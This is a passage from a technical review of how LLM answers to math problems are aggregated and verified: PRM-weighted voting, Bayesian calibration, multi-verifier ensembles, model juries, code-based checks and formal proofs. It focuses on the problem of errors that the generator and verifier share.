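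The verdicts were also less reliable on GSM8K than their high overall accuracy suggested. That accuracy was high because most of the model's solutions were correct, and it accepted 95.5% of those. It caught only 45.3% of its wrong solutions, compared with 80.6% on OlympiadBench. Tan and colleagues found that the verdicts worked best when the model tested the answer, for example by substituting it back into the equation. In one failure, the model checked the remainder of a polynomial divided by $x+2$ by repeating its calculation, reached the same wrong value of 13, and accepted it.

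### The missing measurement

In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) come closest to testing a trained PRM on wrong majorities. They drew 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and sorted the problems by how many solutions were correct. They trained their PRM from the same model and used it to choose the highest-scored solution. When more than 60 solutions were correct, the vote reliably chose the right answer, while the PRM sometimes missed it. When fewer than 20 were correct, the vote usually failed, but the PRM still found some of the right answers.

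This suggests that a PRM related to its generator can correct some wrong majorities. It also supports Han and colleagues' simple compromise of keeping any answer with at least half the votes and using the PRM only when no answer has that many. But they plot the outcomes without counting the corrections and losses, and the number of correct solutions doesn't show whether the wrong ones gave the same answer.

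A decisive experiment would use two generators from different families and one PRM trained from each family on the same labels. The two PRMs should be equally accurate on solutions from a third, unrelated generator, so that strength can't explain a difference between them. Researchers would then sample each generator many times per problem and sort its problems by whether the correct answer wins the vote by a wide margin, the vote is close, or a wrong answer wins. For each group, they would report the mean scores of the correct answer and the leading wrong answer, and how many results weighted voting changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If a shared origin matters, each PRM should give higher scores than the other PRM does to the winning wrong answers from its own family's generator. If only strength matters, the two PRMs should do equally well on both generators.

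Such a test needs far more problems than earlier studies have used. About one in ten panels in Shu's main experiment had a close vote, and the 59 close votes gave an interval of about 10 points either way. Halving that interval would take roughly 240 close votes, and therefore about 2,300 panels, preferably on different problems. Firm wrong majorities are even rarer than close votes on MATH-500 with current generators, so most of the problems would have to come from harder sets.

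## Can calibrated weights make up for shared errors?

A verifier's raw score is often a poor weight for a vote. If a process reward model (PRM) gives most wrong solutions about .7 and most right ones about .9, a score of .7 suggests that a solution is wrong, yet an ordinary weighted vote counts it almost as much as one that scores .9. Calibration uses problems with known answers to learn how much a solution with a given score should count. It takes little effort and changes neither model, so it would be a practical remedy if it also corrected for mistakes that the generator and verifier share.

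### A weight from Bayes' rule

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the best weight from Bayes' rule in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. They assume that all candidate answers are equally likely at the start. For each candidate, they calculate how probable the observed solutions and scores would be if that answer were right, then choose the answer that makes these observations most probable.

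The derivation assumes that, given the true answer, the solutions are independent and each solution's score doesn't depend on the other solutions. It also assumes that the generator gives the right answer with probability $q$ and each of the other $m-1$ candidate answers with probability $(1-q)/(m-1)$.

Let $f_1(r)$ and $f_0(r)$ be the probability densities of a score $r$ among correct and wrong solutions. If answer $a$ is right, each solution that ends in $a$ is correct and contributes a factor $q\,f_1(r_i)$ to the probability. Every other solution is wrong and contributes $\frac{1-q}{m-1}f_0(r_i)$. Now divide by the product that would result if every solution were wrong, which is the same for all candidates. Only the solutions that end in $a$ remain, and taking logarithms turns their product into a sum:

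$$\text{total}(a)=\sum_{i:\,a_i=a}\left[\log\frac{f_1(r_i)}{f_0(r_i)}+\log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}\right]$$

The best rule under these assumptions is therefore a weighted vote. The first term in each weight is the evidence from the PRM's score. The second, the generator term, is the same for every solution to a problem and is the value of one vote from a generator this reliable. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and the rule is a plain count of votes, provided $q$ is above $1/m$.

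If $q=.4$ and $m=5$, the generator term is 0.98. A score with density 2 among correct solutions and .5 among wrong ones adds 1.39, giving the solution a weight of 2.37. If the densities are reversed, the score subtracts 1.39 and the weight is about −0.41, so each solution with that score lowers the total for its own answer.

### Fitting the weights

Nobody knows $f_1$, $f_0$ or $q$ for a new problem, so Kuang and colleagues estimated them. One method smooths the scores in the calibration set into two curves, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. It estimates $q$ by converting the PRM's scores for the new problem into probabilities of being correct and averaging them.

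Two simpler methods calculate a solution's weight from its score, $r$, using a fixed formula with one adjustable number, $b$. The linear weight is $r-b$. The logit weight is $\text{logit}(r)-\text{logit}(b)$, where $\text{logit}(r)=\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. In both, a solution that scores below $b$ counts against its answer. The researchers tried a range of values for $b$ and kept the one that gave the most accurate vote on the calibration set.

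They paired each of five generators, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with each of seven PRMs built on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, which gave 35 pairs. On MATH-500, they calibrated on 100 problems, tested on 300 others and drew 112 solutions to each problem. They also used the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with 1,000 problems for calibration and 32 solutions to each problem.

On average over the 35 pairs, the logit weights beat the ordinary weighted vote with about 21.3% of its computation on MATH-500 and 37.1% on MATH. The savings are large partly because the accuracy curves are nearly flat at high sample counts, where even a small rise in accuracy takes many more samples. The table gives the accuracy on MATH-500 with all 112 samples for five of the PRMs, averaged over the generators.

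| PRM | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote | Logit weights | Optimum per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM800K | 53.3 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B | 53.3 | 59.1 | 57.3 | 59.7 | 64.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | 53.3 | 49.4 | 53.9 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-DeepSeek | 53.3 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 54.9 | 60.7 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 61.5 |

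Calibration raised the average from 55.3% to 56.0%, a gain of about two of the 300 test problems. The gain was roughly zero for the two Qwen generators, with both Qwen-based and Llama-based PRMs.

On MATH the average gain for the same five PRMs was 2.0 points. But some of the models had probably seen these training problems before, since Mistral-7B's majority vote was right on 51.3% of them and on only 29.3% of MATH-500. Most of the gain also came from the two DeepSeek generators, at about 4 points each, compared with about half a point for the other three. Oddly, the larger DeepSeek model did worse than the smaller one in the plain vote on MATH. Perhaps a length limit cut off many of its solutions. If so, the calibrated weights may have helped mainly by reducing the influence of unfinished solutions.

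The last column of the table applies the formula with $f_1$, $f_0$ and $q$ estimated separately for each problem from the answer key. No one could do this in ordinary use, but it shows how much accuracy is lost by using a single weighting function for all problems. Kuang and colleagues also tried replacing one estimated term at a time with its per-problem optimum. With the same PRMs and 32 samples, the smoothing method averaged 58.3%. The optimal score term raised this to 61.1%, the optimal generator term to 61.8%, and both to 64.5%. They tried to train a model to predict the right function for each problem, but it "struggles to fit and generalize".

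### What the assumptions rule out

It is a reasonable approximation to treat the solutions as independent, because each sample is a separate draw, but not to treat their scores as independent if many solutions contain the same mistake. Suppose a score of .9 is three times as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones. One such score is evidence of 3 to 1 for its answer, and the formula multiplies twenty of them to get $3^{20}$ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If all twenty solutions repeat one mistake that the PRM doesn't detect, the other nineteen scores add almost no evidence. Kuang and colleagues list their independence assumptions as a limitation.

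The assumption that wrong answers are equally likely matters more here, because it rules out a wrong consensus on any problem the generator solves reasonably often. Suppose again that the correct answer $c$ has probability .3, a wrong answer $w$ has .5, and four other wrong answers have .05 each. With $q=.3$ and $m=6$, the formula implies that each wrong answer gets about 14% of the votes, so an answer with half of them would be almost certain to be right. Before the PRM's scores are added, each vote contributes 0.76 to its answer's total. With 100 samples, $w$'s expected lead of 20 votes over $c$ therefore gives odds of about 4 million to 1 in favour of $w$.

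If $q$ is below $1/m$, the generator term is negative and each vote counts against its answer. A rule given the generator's true success rate on each problem could therefore sometimes count votes against a wrong majority answer. This may partly explain why the optimal generator term helped so much.

But the smoothing method estimates $q$ from the PRM's own scores. Suppose those scores imply a .9 probability of being correct for solutions that end in $w$, .6 for those that end in $c$, and .1 for the rest. The estimate of $q$ is then .65, more than twice the true value, and each vote is worth 2.23 instead of 0.76. A shared error distorts both terms in the same direction. In the experiments, the average error in $q$ was above .2 for most PRMs.

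Kuang and colleagues simulated a case where the smoothing method's assumptions about the scores hold. They replaced the PRM's scores with random ones, drawn from one distribution for all correct solutions and another for all wrong ones. The smoothing method did best, with 57.1% against 54.9% for the ordinary weighted vote. However, the simulation excludes shared errors by design, because common wrong answers get no higher scores than rare ones.

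### Why some weights are negative

The per-problem optimum often gave low-scoring solutions a negative weight. Kuang and colleagues interpret a low score as evidence against the answer. If a PRM rates a solution as poor, repeating that kind of solution shouldn't make its answer more credible. Negative weights can arise even without shared errors. A good PRM seldom gives a correct solution a low score, so $f_1/f_0$ is small at low scores and its logarithm is far below zero. An ordinary weighted vote can't use this evidence because its weights are scores between 0 and 1, which never subtract from an answer's total.

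As further support, they report that the best value of $b$ was above zero for every generator. This was bound to happen for the logit weights, since the search covered only values between 0 and 1. The linear weights are a fairer test because their search ran from −1 to 1.

Negative weights can correct a wrong majority that an ordinary weighted vote leaves in place. One example is the earlier case with $p(c)=.3$, $p(w)=.5$ and mean scores of .8 for $c$ and .7 for $w$. With the linear weight, $c$ overtakes $w$ if

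$$.3\,(.8-b)>.5\,(.7-b)$$

which holds for any $b$ above .55. At $b=.75$, each solution that ends in $w$ has an average weight of −.05, so more votes for $w$ only push it further down.

If the two answers swap roles, the same values of $b$ overturn a correct majority, so negative weights carry the same risk as the pessimistic rule.

Yang Shu offers a different explanation in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*. If a PRM makes the same errors as its generator, its scores add little to the votes, but a rule could use them to cancel the shared bias by giving the PRM a negative weight. Shu presents this as a hypothesis and suggests testing it by measuring a real PRM's accuracy on close votes and by working out how replacing one vote relates to weighted voting.

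In Kuang and colleagues' account, low-scored solutions have negative weights and high-scored ones have positive weights, so the rule still follows the PRM. Cancelling a shared bias would instead mean going against the PRM, so that a high score lowers an answer's total. Shu says Kuang and colleagues found that the best weight for the PRM itself is often negative and blamed the independence assumption, but their paper contains neither the finding nor the explanation.

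No one has tested the explanations against each other. Experiments with the linear and logit weights couldn't distinguish them, because both weights always rise with the score. A test would have to allow weights that fall as the score rises, and compare PRMs that share their generator's errors with equally accurate PRMs that don't.

### How correlation can make a weight negative

Shu's idea has a precedent in economics. Bates and Granger studied how to combine two forecasts of the same quantity in a 1969 paper on airline passenger numbers, which Cambridge University Press later reprinted as *The Combination of Forecasts* (2010). Suppose both forecasts are right on average, their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. If the two weights have to add up to 1, the weight on the first forecast that minimises the expected squared error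 is

$$w_1=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If the first forecast is the noisier one, its weight is negative when $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. With errors of size 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.7, the noisier forecast gets a weight of $-0.4/2.2$, or about −0.18, and the better one gets 1.18.

This works because the two forecasts tend to miss on the same side, and the noisier one tends to miss by more. Suppose the noisier forecast is 104 and the better one is 102. The gap suggests that both are too high, so the combination is about 101.6, below both. Its expected squared error is .93, modestly lower than the better forecast's 1.

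The analogy with votes is loose. Forecast errors have a size and a direction, so one can subtract part of an error that two forecasts share. Final answers are categories, so if a generator and a PRM both favour 12 when the answer is 18, there is no error of −6 to subtract. Minimising squared error is also a different goal from picking the right answer most often.

By Bayes' rule, a high score should count against an answer only if, among answers with the same number of votes, wrong ones get high scores more often than right ones. Suppose that among answers with 60% of the votes, a PRM gives a high score to 85% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A high score is then very slight evidence against the answer. Correlation too weak to cause this makes the score less informative but doesn't reverse its meaning, so correlated errors alone don't justify a negative weight.

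Even for forecasts, negative weights are hard to use. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that the best weights are unstable when two forecasts are highly correlated and about equally accurate. If their error sizes are 1.1 and 1, the noisier forecast gets a weight of −.38 at a correlation of .95, but +.19 at .85. A small mistake in estimating the correlation can reverse the weight's sign. Economists usually set negative weights to zero, which often improves the forecast because it makes the weights more stable. Radchenko and colleagues found that a cut-off other than zero was often better still.

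*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes early comparisons in which combinations that ignored correlations did better than those that tried to estimate them. Bates and Granger had also advised ignoring correlations. Researchers who calibrate verifiers have far more data than an economist with a few decades of forecasts, so the lesson may not fully apply. But only a small part of that data comes from problems where shared errors matter.

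### Combining many weak verifiers

Researchers can also combine many verifiers instead of calibrating one, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) did this with 33 reward models and prompted judges in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Their system, Weaver, needs correct labels for only about 1% of the problems, or five to ten.

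Weaver turns every verifier's score into a yes or no and drops verifiers that say yes or no too often to be informative. It then estimates how accurate the remaining ones are from how often they agree. If a share $\pi$ of the solutions is correct, and verifiers $i$ and $j$ accept correct solutions at rates $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$ and wrong ones at rates $f_i$ and $f_j$, the chance that both accept a solution is

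$$\pi\,\tau_i\tau_j+(1-\pi)\,f_i f_j$$

Weaver gets $\pi$ from the labelled problems. From the verdicts, it gets how often each verifier's verdict is yes and how often both verdicts in each pair are yes. It then finds the acceptance rates that best fit these frequencies, uses them to calculate the probability that each solution is correct, and returns the solution with the highest probability. Weaver is therefore a form of best-of-N with a combined score, and doesn't count votes for answers.

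With 100 solutions per problem from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver solved 93.4% of MATH-500, compared with 83.0% for majority voting and 98.6% for a perfect verifier. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and verifiers no larger than that, it solved 80.0%, compared with 69.0% for majority voting. These gains are much larger than those from calibrating a single PRM. The choice of verifiers mattered a great deal, though. Four ways of dropping uninformative verifiers gave accuracies on MATH-500 ranging from 83.4%, hardly better than majority voting, to 93.4%.

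The equation above holds only if the verifiers' errors are independent among correct solutions and among incorrect ones. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two verifiers accept the same random half. Each verifier is useless, but together they accept the same 50% of solutions, as two perfect verifiers would. Weaver's method would estimate that both are perfect if it used only their verdicts. Adding more verifiers can reveal the problem, but not if most of them share the error.

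Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an average correlation of only .02 to .04 between verifier scores and take this as a sign of diversity. That is surprisingly low for useful verifiers. Two verifiers that each accept 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones would have a correlation of .36 if their errors were independent and half the solutions were correct, because both verdicts depend on whether the solution is correct. The low average therefore doesn't show that the errors are independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues themselves attribute the shrinking benefit of extra verifiers to "correlated biases on hard examples".

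*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined the dependence directly in the same data and found that verifiers remain correlated after accounting for whether solutions are right. An older method that weights verifiers as if they were independent did worse than a simple average in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE instead uses a method that needs no labels. If errors are independent within every group of three verifiers, the ratio of a group's three-way covariance to the covariance of two of its members depends only on the third. FUSE sets the verifiers' thresholds for "yes" so that each verifier's ratio varies as little as possible across the pairs it is grouped with. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracies and fits a rule for combining their original scores. It usually did about as well as Weaver or better.

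FUSE still requires more than half of the verifiers to be better than chance on the given problem. Without labels, the same verdicts could mean that most verifiers are right or that most are wrong, so the method has to assume that the majority is right, just as a plain vote does with solutions. If a mistake misled most verifiers, FUSE would give more weight to those verifiers and less to the few that caught it.

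A more direct approach is to measure the dependence and adjust for it. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) examines 18 models from six families and finds that the more strongly a judge depends on a model, the more likely it is to overrate that model's answers. It uses three models as verifiers and gives less weight to those that duplicate each other or depend on the model they are checking. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, these weights did better than a majority vote of the verifiers and better than weights based on accuracy alone. Of these methods, this one comes closest to correcting for shared errors. But it can only reduce a verifier's influence, so at least one of the others has to recognise the mistake.

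### Consulting the PRM only when the vote is uncertain

Another approach is to limit when the verifier can change the result. Han and colleagues consult the PRM only when no answer has half the votes. This protects clear majorities from the PRM's mistakes, but it also accepts a wrong answer that has half the votes without checking it.

They also proposed a rule that always uses both signals. For each answer, it takes the share of the votes and the mean PRM score, rescales each so that the highest value among the answers is 1 and the lowest is 0, and averages the two. It did better than the hybrid with the cut-off at half the votes in most settings, particularly on problems where 20 to 40 of 128 samples were correct. But the rescaling removes the size of the differences. If there are only two answers and the PRM scores the less common one higher, each answer gets 1 on one signal and 0 on the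 other, so they tie whether the votes split 65 to 63 or 127 to 1.

With solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, both rules beat the plain vote and the PRM alone for all three PRMs tested. The choice of rule could matter on fewer than 150 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, because all 128 solutions were correct on more than half of the problems and none were correct on roughly 100.

With GPT-4o as the generator, the rules failed to improve on the PRM in two of three comparisons on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. In those two, the majority vote was much less accurate than the PRM. Han and colleagues accept this as a limitation, since an inaccurate vote adds little useful information. So these rules work best when the majority is rarely wrong.

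### A confident wrong consensus

Calibration can correct a large wrong majority if the verifier scores the right answer higher and the weights can go below zero. If the verifier instead scores the wrong answer higher, with $p(c)=.3$, $p(w)=.5$ and mean scores of .6 for $c$ and .9 for $w$, the linear weight puts $c$ ahead of $w$ only if $b$ is above 1.35. But then every solution has a negative weight, and one of the rare wrong answers wins because it has the fewest votes. The same holds for any weight that rises with the score, provided solutions with the same answer get the same score.

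A more flexible function could give high scores a low weight, but only if the calibration data supported it. Suppose that on 90% of problems a PRM gives high scores to 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. On the other 10% it shares the generator's error, and gives high scores to 60% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. If every problem has equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, 78% of correct solutions and 18% of wrong ones get high scores overall. The calibrated weight therefore treats a high score as evidence of more than 4 to 1 in favour of an answer, even on the problems with the shared error, where it is evidence of 3 to 2 against.

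A better rule would have to recognise the tenth problem without the answer key. Agreement among the samples is a poor guide, because they can agree just as strongly on a wrong answer. The PRM's scores don't help either, because they are themselves wrong on this problem. This is probably one reason Kuang and colleagues couldn't train a model to predict the right weights for each problem. Calibration can correct a verifier that is too lenient in general, but not one that is lenient about a particular mistake and otherwise accurate.

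### From easy calibration problems to hard ones

Weights also have to work on problems unlike those used to fit them. Kuang and colleagues tested this across subjects with MMLU-Pro questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a multi-subject PRM. When they calibrated and tested the logit weights on the same subject, accuracy averaged 58.8%, compared with 57.7% for the ordinary weighted vote. When they calibrated on one subject and tested on the others, it averaged 58.2%, compared with 57.6%. The small gain thus fell by about half, from 1.1 percentage points to 0.6. The smoothing method did worse than the ordinary weighted vote in both tests.

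Testing on a new subject is different from testing on harder problems, which affect both terms of the formula. Suppose that on the calibration problems the generator is right 60% of the time, there are ten candidate answers, and a score of .8 is four times as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones. The formula then gives a solution with that score a weight of 4.0. On a harder set, suppose the generator is right 10% of the time and its wrong solutions are convincing enough to score .8 just as often as correct ones. The right weight there is zero, so anyone who kept the old weight would be giving 4.0 to votes that carry no information.

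Results from Weaver suggest that difficulty matters in practice. Saad-Falcon and colleagues grouped problems by how often the generator solved them and adjusted the verifiers' thresholds within each group. For the 8-billion-parameter generator, the best combination of groups and thresholds raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 80.0% to 84.3%. For the 70-billion-parameter generator, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 95.2%, but grouping without new thresholds lowered it. They used the answer key to form the groups, so the method isn't usable yet.

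On 72% of the olympiad problems from AIMO 2024, an AI mathematics contest, fewer than a tenth of the smaller generator's samples were correct. Weaver had trouble finding the correct answers. Most calibration studies use problems that the generator solves fairly often, because $f_1$ can't be estimated without correct solutions. As a result, there is the least evidence for the fitted weights on the problems where a wrong consensus is most likely.

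## Do checks from outside the generator remove shared errors?

Calibration can't help if the verifier doesn't detect the mistake. A check from outside the generator might help, as long as it doesn't repeat the step that went wrong. Researchers have tried solutions from other model families, programs that test the answer, and formal proofs that software checks. A model from another company has different weights, but it is given the same question and was probably trained on much of the same text. A program calculates exactly and a proof checker makes no logical mistakes, but both depend on a language model, which determines what the program calculates and translates the problem for the proof checker.

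### A jury of other models

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other families (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then solved the problem once each, without seeing those solutions. Each of the 12 solutions scored one point for every outside model that reached the same answer. The rule returned the highest-scoring answer and broke ties by how many of the 12 solutions gave each answer.

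Liu compared this jury with a majority vote, with Qwen3-235B scoring its own solutions, and with four trained verifiers, each picking the solution it scored highest. The table gives the percentage correct for each method.

| Problems | Majority vote | Self-scored | Best trained verifier | Jury | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.7 | 95.9 | not tested | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| MATH-500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
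| OlympiadBench | 65.4 | 62.2 | not tested | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 26.3 | 32.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

The four trained verifiers were two PRMs from the Qwen team, the outcome reward model AceMath-72B, and the generative verifier ThinkPRM-14B. On MATH-500, the jury beat AceMath-72B by five problems, a gap that could be due to chance, and the other three by 2.0 to 3.8 points. The jury used only the final answers, while the trained verifiers read the working.

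The net gains imply that the jury corrected at least 29% of the majority vote's errors on MATH-500 and 21% on OlympiadBench. The same calculation gave only 7% and 13% for Montgomery and colleagues' small verifier on AIME. On AIME 2024, the jury found the correct answer every time the generator had produced it, but it solved only six more problems than the majority vote.

This is good evidence that outside models can correct wrong majorities, but it doesn't show that a jury is better than a weighted vote. Liu used the trained verifiers only in best-of-N, not to weight votes. Two of the verifiers also came from the generator's own family, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the models' origin.

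The jury may also have won partly because it was better at solving the problems than the generator. When all four models voted on AIME 2024, they got 70.0% right, compared with the 56.7% that a perfect choice among Qwen3-235B's solutions would have reached. Returning the jury's answer and ignoring the 12 solutions would have been more accurate. Leaving out Claude or Kimi lowered the jury's accuracy to 50%, while leaving out Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

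Liu tested whether combining different models helps even when average accuracy is held constant, by comparing panels of different models with repeated samples from one model. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. The evidence that using different models itself helps therefore comes mostly from one exam with 30 problems.

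### Unanimous wrong answers

A jury of models can't correct a mistake that all its members make. In a case study, Liu reports that the four models, including the generator, all gave the same wrong answer on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 GPQA questions. The first count conflicts with the paper's accuracy figures. On MATH-500, the models were unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those, which leaves about two unanimous errors. The same arithmetic gives these approximate counts for the other sets.

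| Problems | Total | All four agree on a wrong answer | At least three agree on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 18 | 27 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2 | 7 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 27 | 54 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 6 | 19 |

Unanimous errors were rare on MATH-500 and AIME, but they were more common on OlympiadBench (4.0%) than on GPQA (3.0%), so mathematics as a subject doesn't protect a panel from shared mistakes.

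Some of these errors are probably mistakes in the answer key or the grading program. The rate of unanimous errors on GSM8K, 1.4%, is slightly below the 1.7% of problems on which Cobbe and colleagues' contractors disagreed. When Liu read the six GPQA cases, two were correct answers in a different format. In a third, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole where the key had the same quantity per gram. The other three look like real shared errors. In one, every model made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and reached 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. Liu did not review the olympiad cases this way.

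Liu also derived a formula for how often $M$ models should agree on one wrong answer. It uses their average accuracy $a$, the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and the probability $s$ that a model which is wrong gives the most common wrong answer:

$$s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j},\qquad k=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

The product is the chance that all $M$ models are wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that they then all give the common wrong answer. With four models, $a=.8$ and $\rho=.47$, all four are wrong on 6.4% of problems, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. Whether this hurts a vote depends on $s$. All four give the common wrong answer on 0.4% of problems if $s=.5$ and on 2.6% if $s=.8$.

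A more general version, which allows for several common wrong answers, predicted the rate of unanimous errors to within 0.9 percentage points on average over seven benchmarks. It did worst on OlympiadBench, where it predicted 2.2% and the actual rate was 4.0%.

### Correlated models and effective votes

The value of .47 for $\rho$ is Liu's average between models of different families, compared with .52 between Qwen models of different sizes and .68 between repeated samples from one model. So changing the family lowered the correlation only modestly, and on GSM8K and AIME 2025 the models from different families were slightly more correlated than the Qwen models.

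Panels that judge text look even less independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. The errors of two models had an average correlation of .391. Bay and Yearick's formula for effective samples, applied to models instead of samples, turns this into

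$$\frac{9}{1+8\times .391}\approx 2.18$$

effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using different families hardly helped, since the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies.

These are judging tasks with only two or three possible labels, so models that are wrong together often have to give the same wrong label. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard questions were multiple choice, which causes a milder form of this problem. On an open mathematics problem, four models can give four different wrong answers. Kohli's formula gives Liu's four models only 1.7 effective votes on MATH-500, yet their unanimous answers were wrong just 0.5% of the time. Models with few effective votes fail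 on the same problems, but they may still give different wrong answers.

Kohli's warning applies more directly to verifiers that read a solution and call it right or wrong, because they can give only two verdicts. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested 28 models on four such tasks. One task used 400 GSM8K problems, each with a solution, and the researchers had planted an arithmetic error in half of the solutions. The other tasks were checking facts, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions.

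They assumed that each verdict depends on a hidden score with a part that all judges share, and estimated the correlation between those scores. Among open-weight models from different families it averaged about .58 on items that deserved approval and .60 on items that didn't. For repeated samples from one model, the median was 1.00. If each judge is right with probability $p>.5$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the error of a majority vote approaches

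$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the panel grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For judges that are right 80% of the time and a correlation of .6, the limit is about 14%. An endless supply of such judges would remove less than a third of a single judge's errors.

The correlations combine mathematics with three other subjects, and the planted errors may differ from those a generator makes. The study therefore shows that verifiers from different families miss many of the same flaws, but it does not show that they share a particular generator's mistakes.

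In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) measured how often OpenAI verifiers accepted real mathematical mistakes made by Qwen2.5 generators. On GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong solutions from the smallest generator (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter one. On hard MATH problems, it accepted 42% of the wrong solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator, while GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%. Both verifiers are equally unrelated to the generator, so the difference comes from their strength.

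GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct solutions. It rejected 46% of all solutions although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Still, if it was equally likely to accept any wrong answer, a vote weighted by its verdicts could recover the correct answer even when wrong votes outnumbered correct ones by up to 17 to 1. Rajput and colleagues didn't measure whether its false accepts were spread evenly across wrong answers, and the 5% false-accept rate comes from only about 78 wrong solutions.

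### Checking answers by running code

In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-Based Self-Verification*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a version of GPT-4 that wrote Python code, ran it and read the output. They told it to solve each problem and then verify its answer with more code. The verdict could be true, false or uncertain. If it was false, the model was supposed to revise its solution and check again.

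They then weighted the votes by the verdicts. If $n_T(a)$, $n_U(a)$ and $n_F(a)$ are the numbers of solutions with answer $a$ and each verdict, the score of the answer is

$$w_T\,n_T(a)+w_U\,n_U(a)+w_F\,n_F(a)$$

with the largest weight for true and the smallest for false. Without the instruction to verify, GPT-4 solved 69.69% of the MATH problems. With it, a single solution was right 73.54% of the time, and a weighted vote over 16 solutions reached 84.32%. The last step changed both the number of solutions and the rule, so much of that 10.8-point gain may come from sampling. Zhou and colleagues did compare the weighted vote with a plain count of the same samples, and the weighted vote was better at every sample size when verified solutions had the largest weight.

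Asking GPT-4 to check its work by running code raised accuracy, while asking it to check in words lowered accuracy slightly, to 69.29%. The verbal check hurt in four of seven subjects. The code check helped in all seven, by 8.4 points in number theory but only 0.6 in geometry, which is harder to turn into a calculation. Of the solutions that GPT-4 marked as true, 95.88% were correct on average.

The Python interpreter doesn't share GPT-4's arithmetic mistakes, but GPT-4 still chose what to calculate. In the earlier streaming problem, the generator missed the word "each". A program with the same mistake will take 20% off $10 instead of $20 and return 8, so the check will confirm the wrong answer.

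Checking an answer with a different calculation can catch some mistakes. In the problem about the schools, the model answered that each could buy 18 books because it counted lots of a hundred as single books. A program that repeats the division will return 18 again, but one that works backwards from the answer will show that 18 books at 5 dollars each cost 90 dollars, far less than the school's 9,000. This check works only if the model uses the correct price in the second program.

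The check can have a large effect on a vote in either direction. Suppose 10 of 16 solutions give a wrong answer and 6 give the right one, and each vote has a weight of 1 if the check returns true and 0.2 if it returns false. If the code exposes the mistake in all ten, the right answer wins by 6 to 2. If the mistake is a misreading and the code repeats it, all ten pass the check and the wrong answer wins by 10 to 6.

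### Formal proof

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. They can be used to choose between answers. A language model first translates the problem and a candidate answer into a formal statement, such as the statement that the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) is $3\sqrt{13}$. A second model, the prover, then tries to write a proof. If the proof assistant accepts the proof, the statement is true, regardless of the mistakes the prover tends to make elsewhere.

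A selection rule can then prefer proved answers or give them more weight. A failed proof attempt is much weaker evidence, because provers often fail to prove true statements. Most systems therefore use a vote or a reward model when no answer has a proof.

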